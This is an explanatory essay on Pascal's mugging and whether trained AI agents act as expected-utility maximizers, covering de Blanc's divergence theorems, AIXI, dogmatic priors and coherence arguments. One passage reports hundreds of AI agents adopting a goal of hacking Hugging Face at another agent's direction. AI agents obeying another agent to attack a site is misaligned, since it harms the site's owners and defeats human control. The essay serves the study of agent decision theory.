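# Whether deep-learning agents reason as explicit expected-utility maximizers open to Pascal's mugging

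## The mugging argument and the kind of agent it assumes

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. In it, a tiny probability of a vast payoff dominates an agent's calculation and leads to a choice that almost everyone finds absurd, such as handing money to a stranger who claims magic powers. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a person should live as a believer because any chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any finite loss. The mugging reaches a similar result with finite payoffs.

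Philosophers use the case to test theories of rational choice. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence also treat it as a warning that a machine following such a theory exactly might let someone with a good story control what it does. Companies, however, build their AI systems by training large networks on data and rewards, without writing a decision rule into them. Whether the warning applies to these systems depends on what they compute when they choose.

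The rule that gets the agent into trouble is the maximization of expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over every outcome o that might result, of probability times utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

If utility is measured in dollars, a fair coin flip that pays $100 on heads has an expected utility of 50. An expected-utility maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its probabilities start from a prior, the probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence in question. Its utility function is unbounded if utility has no upper limit, so that for any outcome, another can be arbitrarily many times better. Someone who values each additional life saved as much as the first has an unbounded utility function.

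### The threat and the wallet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, introduced the mugging in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and, if refused, threatens to use “magic powers from outside the Matrix” to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

The arrows are a notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall. The known universe has about 10^80 atoms, too few to write this number out in ordinary digits. The mugger's number, which has a fourth arrow, is far larger.

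Yudkowsky had in mind an agent with a universal prior, Ray Solomonoff's formal version of Occam's razor. This prior assigns a probability to every computable hypothesis, and the probability roughly halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that produces the hypothesis. Because a very short program can generate 3^^^^3, the stranger can multiply the stakes almost without limit while barely lengthening the program for his hypothesis.

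Yudkowsky granted that the rest of the story makes the program much longer than the English sentence, because our world would have to be a simulation and the stranger would have to be in touch with an operator outside it. The probability is therefore far smaller than it sounds, but nowhere near as small as 3^^^^3 is large. If it were written as a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has characters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

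Suppose a mugger demands five dollars and threatens 10^30 lives, and an agent gives the threat a credence of 10^-20. The expected loss from refusing is 10^10 lives, or ten billion, which is more people than are now alive. If five dollars spent well elsewhere would save a thousandth of a life, paying the mugger is better by a factor of ten trillion in expected lives saved. It would still be better if the agent's credence were a trillion times lower.

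An old answer to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods with opposite demands, so their infinite rewards cancel. Readers of Yudkowsky's post made the same argument about the mugging. One asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely, when it is equally conceivable that typing “QWERTYUIOP” sets off a massacre in some outer world. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. Even a tiny difference in probability is enough for this reply to work. If the probability of the massacre is 10^-20 and paying lowers it by a millionth of that, the difference is 10^-26, which is worth ten thousand expected lives. With finite stakes of this size, the objection works only if the probabilities cancel exactly, and there is no reason to expect that they will.

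*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) recast the puzzle as a three-page dialogue that involves no threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep the promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably answers that his credence falls as the promise grows. He thinks a payment of 20,000 livres far less likely than one of 100, since he doubts that the man has so much money.

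The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to deliver any finite amount of utility. Pascal assigns a probability of one in a quadrillion to the mugger having such powers, and one in 10 quadrillion to his having them and also keeping any promise, however large. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, for a net gain of nearly 100. Pascal finds no error in the calculation and hands over the wallet. He still has doubts about the mathematics of infinity, but the mugger assures him that the offer involves no infinities.

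Baumann (2009), replying in the same issue of the journal, attributed the mugger's success to the order of events. Pascal fixes the probability that the mugger will keep his promise, whatever it turns out to be, before the mugger names the prize, so the mugger can always name one that is large enough. Pascal's earlier answer about the 20,000 livres would have saved him here too if he had stuck to it.

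### What a mugging needs

Bostrom's Pascal has made several commitments before the mugger arrives. He counts happy days without limit, he rejects risk aversion and temporal discounting, and he acts on the sum. A mugging needs an agent of roughly this kind, and four conditions describe it:

1. The agent's utility grows without limit, or at least very far, as the stakes grow.
2. The tail of its prior shrinks more slowly than the stakes grow.
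3. It chooses by summing over that tail, however improbable the hypotheses there.
4. Some claim brings the hypothesis into the sum.

If any one of these fails, the agent does not pay. Suppose its utility levels off at the value of 10^12 lives. At a credence of 10^-20, the threat is then worth 10^-8 of a life, less than the thousandth of a life that five dollars would save. But a bound protects an agent only if it is low relative to the agent's everyday stakes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) models an agent with a finite set of possible outcomes, which makes its utilities bounded, and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. On such a scale, 10^30 lives could have a utility of 1 and the five dollars a utility of 10^-33, and the threat at credence 10^-20 would outweigh the five dollars by the same factor as before the rescaling.

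Most proposed repairs target the condition on the prior. Robin Hanson, as LessWrong summarizes the debate, suggested a penalty for hypotheses that put someone in a unique position to affect huge numbers of others. Only one person in 3^^^^3 could hold such a position, so the probability falls by about the same factor as the stakes rise. In the small example, the probability falls from 10^-20 to 10^-50, and the expected loss shrinks to 10^-20 of a life. Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses for the memory and running time they need. He thought this was a hack that solves the problem without being obviously true, because an agent with that prior would have reason to suspect that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less computation.

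An agent can also avoid paying the mugger because of how it sums over hypotheses. If it drops every hypothesis with a probability below one in a trillion, the threat never enters the total. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that there may be a principled reason to do this, since such probabilities violate an assumption behind expected-utility theory. An agent that estimates its expectations by imagining a thousand futures, drawn in proportion to its own beliefs, gets much the same protection by accident, because the chance that any of them contains the massacre is about 10^-17. Not every approximation helps. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a bounded AI system that reliably tells two options apart only when their expected utilities differ by more than some fixed amount. An agent with that limitation still pays the mugger, because the difference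 in a mugging is enormous.

The last condition, that the agent considers the mugger's claim, seems easy to meet in Bostrom's story, where the mugger states the claim aloud. An ideal agent such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable maximizer of expected reward under a universal prior, meets it almost automatically, because its expected-reward sum already includes every computable hypothesis and the mugger only changes their weights. Peter de Blanc proved that for a related kind of agent this sum is undefined. A finite system considers few hypotheses, so something has to bring this one to its attention. The claim need not be supernatural. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks only for a pint of beer, and he argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act changes it.

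*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes the popular use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument from low probabilities and huge stakes. That usage would include the argument for buying fire insurance. In the strict sense, the probabilities are so small and the stakes so large that the expected-utility calculation overrides everything else the agent knows. A hypothesis is fantastical when neither past data nor present evidence supports it, and the standard example involves 3^^^^3 simulated people.

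### Three meanings of “maximizes expected utility”

Yudkowsky's worry applied to “an AI which worked by some bounded analogue of Solomonoff induction”, and he noticed that his own mind did not work this way, since he had no inclination to pay the mugger. A program that runs the calculation has no separate faculty, as a human does, for recognizing that the answer is absurd. But calling a system an expected-utility maximizer can mean three different things, and only one of them is that it runs the calculation.

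An explicit expected-utility maximizer represents possible outcomes with their probabilities and utilities, multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, sums the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal does this calculation aloud. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes a model of an agent with the same parts. The agent has a world-model, which includes a rule for how actions change the world, and assigns a utility to each course of events.

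An as-if expected-utility maximizer is a system whose choices some set of probabilities and utilities can describe, regardless of how it makes them. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the principle of maximizing expected utility concerns only which acts an agent chooses, not how it chooses them. Someone who brushes their teeth out of habit may well be maximizing their expected utility, and a musician who stopped to compute the value of each possible next note would ruin the performance. Exact calculation is also infeasible, since just fifty independent yes-or-no propositions combine into 2^50 possible worlds, more than a quadrillion, each of which needs a probability and a utility. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) makes the same distinction for AI systems, noting that an observer can construct a utility function from an agent's preferences even if the agent does not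 know that function.

It is easy to describe a system as maximizing something. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that even a bottle cap perfectly maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A utility function fitted to a system's ordinary choices is also weak evidence of how it would choose when offered a 10^-20 probability of a payoff of 10^30, because nobody has observed it making such a choice. Coherence arguments are meant to provide a reason to think the description still holds in such cases. According to these arguments, capable agents avoid self-defeating choices and so come to act as expected-utility maximizers.

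The phrase can also refer to a system's training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, and an update rule makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The resulting mapping from situations to actions is the system's policy. Training a system on expected reward means pushing its average reward up. Researchers in the field readily talk of maximization. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts among the field's dogmas the “reward hypothesis”, that all goals can be well thought of as the maximization of a reward signal.

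The gradient bandit, a simple algorithm presented in McGill University's lecture slides *Policy-gradient methods*, shows how far this is from explicit calculation. Suppose it can press one of two buttons, left or right. It stores a number for each, called a preference, and converts the two preferences into probabilities of pressing each button, so equal preferences give 50% each. Suppose the preferences are equal, the average reward so far is 0.5, and the algorithm happens to press left and receives 1. It multiplies the step size (0.1, say) by the amount by which the reward exceeded the average (1 − 0.5) and by the probability of the other button (0.5), which gives 0.025. It adds this to the left preference and subtracts it from the right, so it now presses left about 51.2% of the time.

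Averaged over chance, these updates follow the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which it rises fastest. So the training maximizes expected reward in a strict sense. Yet the learner holds no list of outcomes, no probability for any outcome and no estimate of the reward from either button. The running average only scales the updates. Adding 1,000 to both preferences changes nothing, because a preference has no interpretation in terms of reward. If someone tells the learner that the right button has a 10^-20 chance of saving 10^30 lives, it has no way to take in that information.

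Real systems replace the two preferences with a neural network, a function that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a probability for each action. The function has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them in small steps to improve the score. Deep learning uses such networks with many layers. A network can encode far more than two preferences, and possibly a calculation of expected utility. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Evolution selected plants for reproductive fitness, but plants only carry out the heuristics that resulted. It selected humans for fitness too, and humans do plan, but often for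 ends other than spreading their genes.

In their toy case, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would earn the same reward during training either way. So even a network that plans may not plan to maximize reward. But *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that simple reward training can produce an inner algorithm that models its environment and plans to maximize reward, even though the outer algorithm contains no model of anything. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence about the particular system.

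### From game players to agents with tools

Reinforcement learning on its own produces policies that play games or control robots by mapping a screen or a set of sensor readings to a move. A few of these policies include explicit planning by design. TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues mention, searches a tree of possible futures to help estimate the value of each action. Even then, the estimate covers only what the agent's model can represent, and the agent's inputs don't include a stranger's story about other worlds.

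Developers train a language model differently, starting with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, with no reward for acting in the world. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and often apply reinforcement learning, with people or programs scoring its answers. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from this "post-training". *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a simple picture of how the trained model works. It reads the input, computes the next symbols, appends them, clears its workspace and repeats until it writes a symbol that marks the end. In this picture, only the text carries over from one step to the next, so a long calculation of expected utility would have to leave traces there, though a short one could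 take place within a single step.

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* describes them as generating and comparing several outcomes before they select one. That sounds closer to how Bostrom's Pascal reasons than to anything a gradient bandit does. Agents with tools also browse the web, write and run code, and carry out projects, and they read text written by strangers. *Math for AI safety* reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, a goal that another AI agent, not a human, had given them. The incident is evidence that a message can redirect such agents, but not that they weigh tiny probabilities of vast payoffs.

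So there may well be no single answer for all trained systems. A game-playing policy fails the last of the four conditions because it cannot process the mugger's claim. A language model can process it, and its pretraining text may include Yudkowsky's post and the replies to it, but predicting text doesn't require it to act on the product of 10^-20 and 10^30. A reasoning model can calculate that product correctly and then call it absurd, as most of the people it learned from would. With tools, the calculation need not take place in the network. An engineer could write a short program that asks a language model for probabilities and utilities, multiplies them, and carries out whichever action scores highest. That program would be an explicit expected-utility maximizer, and whether it paid the mugger would depend on the numbers the model supplied.

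## What is proved about ideal agents with a universal prior

In two papers, Peter de Blanc proved that an idealized agent with a universal prior and an unbounded, computable utility function always faces hypotheses whose stakes are large enough to outweigh their low probability. His conclusion is stranger than Yudkowsky's, because his agent cannot rank its options at all.

### The prior and AIXI's decision rule

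A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program. If its input bits are chosen by coin flips, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^-ℓ, which is about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program. The universal prior gives a hypothesis the combined probability of all the programs that produce it, so the shortest ones count most. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a broader definition, in which a universal prior is any assignment of positive weights to all computable environments that add up to at most 1. The usual weight for an environment is 2^-K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for it.

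Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), joined this prior to ordinary decision theory. An agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment's responses can, in principle, work out the best plan, and Hutter saw nothing new in that. His proposal was to put the universal prior where the unknown true probabilities belong. The resulting agent, AIXI, acts in cycles. In each one it outputs an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. In the notation of *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI*, slightly simplified, its action in cycle k is:

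aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^-ℓ(q)

The braces show what each operation ranges over, and the formula is easiest to read from the right:

- The last sum takes one possible history, a full list of actions, observations and rewards up to the final cycle m. It adds up the weights 2^-ℓ(q) of all programs q that would produce those observations and rewards on the machine U if the agent took those actions. This is the prior probability of the history.
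- The bracket is the total reward from now until cycle m, which plays the part of utility.
- Each Σ over o and r averages over what the environment might send back.
- Each max assumes that the agent will choose its best action at that later point, knowing what it has seen by then.
- The argmax picks the action that starts the best plan.

Suppose that one cycle remains and only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 only for pressing left. The other is 13 bits long and gives a reward of 1 only for pressing right. The first program has eight times the weight because it is three bits shorter, so once the weights are scaled to add up to 1, pressing left has an expected reward of 8/9 and pressing right 1/9. If the longer program gave a reward of 9 instead, pressing right would have an expected reward of 1, and AIXI would press right.

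### Why the sum has no value

Suppose there are infinitely many hypotheses, and the nth has probability 2^-n and utility 3^n. The probabilities add up to 1, but the nth term of the expected utility is (3/2)^n, so the sum grows without bound. If the utilities grew as 1.9^n instead, the sum would be 19. With a prior that shrinks this quickly, expected utility stays finite as long as utility grows slowly enough.

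A theorem in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) implies that, under a universal prior, no unbounded computable utility function grows slowly enough for expected utility to converge. This holds even if utility is only the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of lives saved. In the theorem, the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has seen the function's output for finitely many inputs and is considering an untried input k. Its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the outputs so far. The expected utility of trying k is the sum, over hypotheses f, of the probability of f times the utility of the output f(k).

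De Blanc assumes that the probability of each of these computable hypotheses is at least some positive computable function of the program's position in a list of all programs. The prior itself need not be computable. He also assumes that the absolute value of the utility function is at least as large as some unbounded computable function. The proof has four steps.

1. Let B(x) be the largest number that any program up to position x in the list outputs on input k, leaving out programs that never finish. B rises above every computable function infinitely often. Suppose that some computable function F stayed above B everywhere. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, a program can make use of its own position in the list, so there is a program at some position p that computes F(p) and outputs it. Then B(p) is at least F(p), a contradiction.
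2. Each program n that finishes on k yields a new hypothesis. On inputs the agent has already tried, the hypothesis repeats the known outputs. On any other input it runs program n on k and then searches for an output whose utility is at least as large as the resulting number. The search succeeds because the utility has no limit, and a program can carry it out because the lower bound on the utility is computable.
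3. The recipe in the second step is mechanical, and so is the floor under the probabilities. So there is a computable function q(x) at least as large as 1 divided by the probability of any hypothesis built from the programs up to position x.
4. By the first step, B rises above q infinitely often. Each time it does, one of the new hypotheses has a utility, in absolute value, of at least 1 divided by its probability. Probability times utility is then at least 1 in size.

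A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge, while a bounded utility function always gives a convergent sum. De Blanc therefore concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

Some repairs to the mugging break the theorem's assumption that the prior has a computable floor. A prior that divided each hypothesis's weight by the payoff it describes, which is roughly Hanson's penalty applied to every hypothesis, would have no such floor. If it had one, a program could compute its own floor and output a payoff too large for it. A penalty on running time falls outside the theorem for a similar reason, but that doesn't guarantee a finite sum. A program can write a hundred-digit number in about a hundred steps, so a penalty proportional to running time would do little to offset the payoff for an agent that valued the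 number itself.

### Policies and perceptions

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result from an agent that chooses one input to one that, like AIXI, acts and perceives in turn forever. The agent evaluates policies, and its utility depends on its whole infinite sequence of perceptions. Every computable environment again has a positive probability with a computable lower bound. Because no program can examine an infinite sequence, de Blanc requires a program that can examine a finite stretch of perceptions and certify, for some stretches, that utility will exceed a given number whatever comes after. Such stretches must exist for every number.

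Given these assumptions, the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If utility is instead unbounded below in the same sense, expected utility is either undefined or minus infinity. If utility is unbounded in both directions, expected utility is undefined.

Each environment in this proof plays back a fixed sequence of perceptions, starting with everything the agent has perceived so far and continuing with ones that certify enormous utility. Because each environment gave the past perceptions a probability of 1, updating on them never lowers the environment's own probability. Learning therefore doesn't remove the problem, even after a thousand years of experience.

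There is also no reason to expect the difference between two policies' sums to converge. The tapes ignore the agent's actions, so they contribute the same amount to every policy and cancel in the subtraction. But an environment that plays the tape only if the agent hands over five dollars is just as computable, and so is one that plays it only if the agent refuses. These environments add enormous terms of both signs to the difference. The reply that opposite gods cancel therefore works no better here than it did against the mugger.

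### Divergence and mugging

If an agent's expected-utility sums diverge, the expected utilities of paying the mugger and refusing him are both undefined, as are those of ordinary actions like brushing one's teeth. The agent then has no highest total to act on, so the theorem doesn't prove that AIXI-like agents pay muggers, although it is sometimes taken to. In Bostrom's version, by contrast, Pascal's sum is finite and gives him a definite answer.

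The two problems are connected, because an agent that avoids divergence by considering only finitely many hypotheses can still be mugged. In the toy example with utilities of 3^n, the first 20 hypotheses give a total expected utility of about 9,973. The last of them, with a probability of just under one in a million, supplies a third of that total, and adding a twenty-first would raise it by half. The agent's choices therefore depend mostly on where its list of hypotheses stops and on who can add another.

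### The ways out

De Blanc lists four assumptions that one could give up. One is that the agent cares only about its perceptions. If it cared about its friends themselves, for example, and not just its impressions of them, his theorem would no longer apply, though he suspects that the argument extends to some such agents. Another is that the utility function is computable. De Blanc's example of an uncomputable one values a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity. This utility is unbounded, but it rises only about as fast as program length, because a short program cannot produce a very complex sequence. The weight of a program halves with every added bit, so expected utility converges, just as the sum of n × 2^-n converges to 2.

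The agent could also consider only some computable environments, or its utility could be bounded. De Blanc calls bounding utility perhaps the simplest approach, and some axioms for rational preference require it anyway.

For AIXI, Leike and Hutter assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the discount factors have a finite sum. The value of any policy is then between 0 and 1, so the divergence theorem does not apply, and an optimal policy exists.

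Convergence is a weak guarantee, because unlikely hypotheses can still supply most of the expected utility. If we cap the utilities in the toy example at 1,000, the expected utility is about 47, and the hypotheses from the tenth onward, which together have a probability of one in 512, supply 4% of it. With a cap of one million, the expected utility is about 630 and the same hypotheses supply 82%. AIXI's definition does not specify how far the cap is above the agent's everyday stakes.

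*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions over histories. To ensure that an optimal policy exists, it requires the utility function to be continuous, meaning that as a history unfolds, the best and worst utilities still possible converge to the same number, so the distant future eventually stops mattering. In the paper's example of a utility function without this property, an agent gets 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, with no discounting, and 0 if it never presses. Waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is optimal even though utility never reaches 1.

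The continuity condition also rules out the agents in de Blanc's theorem, whose utility functions are unbounded. Wyeth and Hutter assume finite sets of actions and perceptions, which makes the space of histories compact, and a continuous function on a compact space is bounded. Their generalization therefore allows AIXI a wider range of utility functions, but only bounded ones.

Some programs in the universal prior stop producing output partway, and no algorithm can exclude them all, so the prior doesn't assign part of its probability to any continuation. Researchers have usually interpreted this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance, and study a rule that assumes the worst continuation that remains possible.

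An agent's preferred policy can depend on whether it treats the end of an interaction as death or uses the worst-case rule. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can earn 1 per step safely, or 2 per step with a one-half chance at each step that the interaction ends. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If ending means death, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. Under the worst-case rule, the risky policy is worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it, because the worst thing that can follow in this environment is a reward of 1 forever. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that pessimism is justified, and they leave open how an agent should treat probability that its hypotheses don't assign.

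### How much the programming language matters

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. This hardly matters for pure prediction, since changing the universal Turing machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. De Blanc's theorem doesn't depend on the machine either, since any universal prior of the usual kind has the lower bound on probabilities that his proof needs. But the choice of machine does affect which hypotheses have enough weight to influence a bounded agent's actions, and Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice can make an agent behave very badly.

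"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic prior" from any computable policy, however poor. The construction uses an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it gets a reward of 0 forever, which the paper calls hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. The prior is still universal because every environment keeps some positive weight.

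If ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99% confident in the hell hypothesis. It expects less than 0.01 from any deviation, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it would stick with a policy that predicts one bit in three correctly, although random guessing would get half right.

Experience can't correct the agent, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as it obeys. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of actions it takes, but generally not of actions it doesn't take. An agent that always pays the mugger would likewise have difficulty learning that refusing is harmless.

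The threat here has a high probability and the rewards are bounded, so this isn't strictly Pascal's mugging. But it shows that bounding utility doesn't protect an agent from control by threats if its prior makes them probable. Leike and Hutter regard such reference machines as unnatural, but they know of no accepted definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator between machines doesn't rule them out, since at ε = 0.01 the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. They also note that an agent short-sighted enough to care only about its next reward is immune to threats of hell.

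### An agent that predicts itself

AIXI searches through every plan, which looks very different from what a trained network does. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) replaces most of that search with prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, keeps the universal mixture over environments and adds a mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. For each available action, it estimates the expected reward from taking that action now and then behaving as predicted. It takes the action with the highest estimate and updates the policy mixture on what it did. Since each choice is at least as good as the predicted behaviour, the predictions gradually come to include the improvements.

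Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero over time. The proof requires that Self-AIXI's own policy be among the policies it considers, and that Self-AIXI be "sensible off-policy", a condition that limits how much worse it may fare after actions it would not normally take. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition outside exotic cases. Convergence can fail, however. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that, for some computable environment and some reference machine, an agent planning any fixed number of steps ahead fails to converge to the infinite-horizon planner, and that Self-AIXI therefore doesn't always converge to AIXI. This is presumably because the off-policy condition does not hold there.

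Self-AIXI can match an ideal planner's performance without running the planner's search, so the absence of a visible search in a trained system doesn't prove that it will act differently from AIXI. But Self-AIXI still calculates expected utility. It estimates each action's value by averaging over every environment in the universal mixture, weighted by probability, and a hypothesis with a heavy enough tail would enter that average as it enters AIXI's. The convergence result also covers only long-run performance along the histories the agent actually produces, so it doesn't guarantee how the agent will respond to a single strange offer early on.

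### What a finite network lacks and what it might share

A trained network has a fixed number of weights stored with limited precision, so it cannot give a separate positive probability to each of infinitely many environments or represent an unbounded utility. The largest value in the common 32-bit number format is about 3.4 × 10^38. A system with tools can write programs and consider more hypotheses as it goes, but at any moment it has considered only finitely many. De Blanc's divergence therefore cannot literally occur in either. Hutter described a computable version of AIXI that, in every cycle, runs all programs up to a chosen length for a limited time and takes the best output. With a length limit of 100 bits, that is more than 10^30 programs, and no trained network does anything like this.

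None of this rules out a mugging. A credence of 10^-20, a payoff of 10^30 lives and their product all fit within the 32-bit floating-point format. A network could favour hypotheses with short descriptions, though whether trained networks do is an empirical question. It could also have learned to value outcomes far larger than everyday stakes. Like Self-AIXI, it could choose well by predicting its own behaviour, and Catt and colleagues suggest large language models as natural predictors for such an agent. They add that their guarantees no longer hold if the predictor is a black box that doesn't update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as is the case for anyone who builds an agent from a language model today.

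## Whether coherence theorems show that capable systems become expected-utility maximizers

De Blanc's theorems and AIXI both assume an agent that maximizes expected utility, but a neural network is not guaranteed to be one. The best-known reason to expect a network to become one is the coherence argument, which holds that any other way of choosing is self-defeating. The argument draws on results in decision theory that derive expected utility from conditions on an agent's preferences.

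### Four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, published the most famous of these results in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so leaving an umbrella at home might be the prospect of an 80% chance of getting wet and a 20% chance of staying dry. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the four axioms in roughly this form:

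- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a high enough chance of A with C as the alternative, and would keep B if the chance of A were low enough.
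- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if it had a utility function and maximized its expected value. Suppose an agent prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. We can set the utility of the car at 1 and of nothing at 0. Continuity guarantees that some chance of the car is as good as getting the bicycle for certain. If that chance is 20%, the bicycle has a utility of 0.2. Independence lets us replace a bicycle with a 20% chance of the car inside any gamble, so a 50% chance of the bicycle is as good as a 10% chance of the car. Every gamble reduces in this way to a probability of winning the car, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher probability.

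The independence axiom makes an agent multiply utilities by probabilities. An agent that ignores any probability below one in a trillion, which is one way to avoid the mugging, violates this axiom. It prefers saving a million lives to saving one, but it is indifferent between a 10^-13 chance of saving a million and a 10^-13 chance of saving one, because it ignores both chances. So if coherence arguments show that capable systems must satisfy the axioms, they also show that capable systems will not avoid the mugging this way.

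### Money pumps

Money pumps link violations of the axioms to self-defeat. They are sequences of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leave it worse off by its own standards. The axioms themselves don't include any condition about losses.

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Steve Omohundro's example of an agent that prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose. Suppose the agent will pay $10 for a taxi to a city it prefers. Starting in San Francisco, it rides to Oakland, then to San Jose, then back to San Francisco. It has lost $30 and still wants to go to Oakland, so it can keep losing money this way. An agent with transitive preferences over the three cities would not pay to go around this loop.

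Violating the independence axiom can also expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers $24 for certain to a 90% chance of $30, but prefers a 9% chance of $30 to a 10% chance of $24. Many people have preferences like these. A machine has a 10% chance of reaching a second stage, where a switch determines whether it pays $24 or gives a 90% chance of $30. The switch starts at $24. Before the machine runs, that setting gives the agent a 10% chance of $24 and the other gives a 9% chance of $30, so the agent pays a cent to flip the switch. If the machine reaches the second stage, the choice is between $24 for certain and a 90% chance of $30, so the agent pays another cent to flip the switch back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, the agent loses two cents if the machine reaches the second stage and one cent if it doesn't.

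### The argument and its conclusion

Omohundro proposed the coherence argument in 2007, and Yudkowsky developed it. Yudkowsky opens *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) by asking why expected utility, a formalism that happens to be popular with academics, should matter to an artificial intelligence. The money pump is supposed to be the reason. Bales reconstructs the argument with two premises, that a money pump supports each axiom and that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities or better, will not be exploitable by money pumps. It follows that such systems will satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximized expected utility. He adds that the argument is useful only if this conclusion helps us predict what the systems will do.

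The conclusion concerns only whether systems behave as if they maximize expected utility, since Bales takes no position on what goes on inside them. It could still matter for the mugging, because a system that behaves exactly like a maximizer with an unbounded utility function will hand over the wallet even if it never calculates expected utility.

Bales thinks the argument fails at every step. He rejects the last step because of an objection that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised in 2018.

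### Any behaviour maximizes something

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains Shah's objection using a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 to anything else. Such a function exists for every possible pattern of behaviour, so knowing only that a system maximizes the expectation of some utility function doesn't help predict what it will do.

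The trick also makes falling for a money pump compatible with maximizing expected utility. Bales imagines an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. The agent may like bananas best at one moment, carrots best at the next and apples best at the one after. In this sense, a system is an expected-utility maximizer whether it refuses or pays the mugger.

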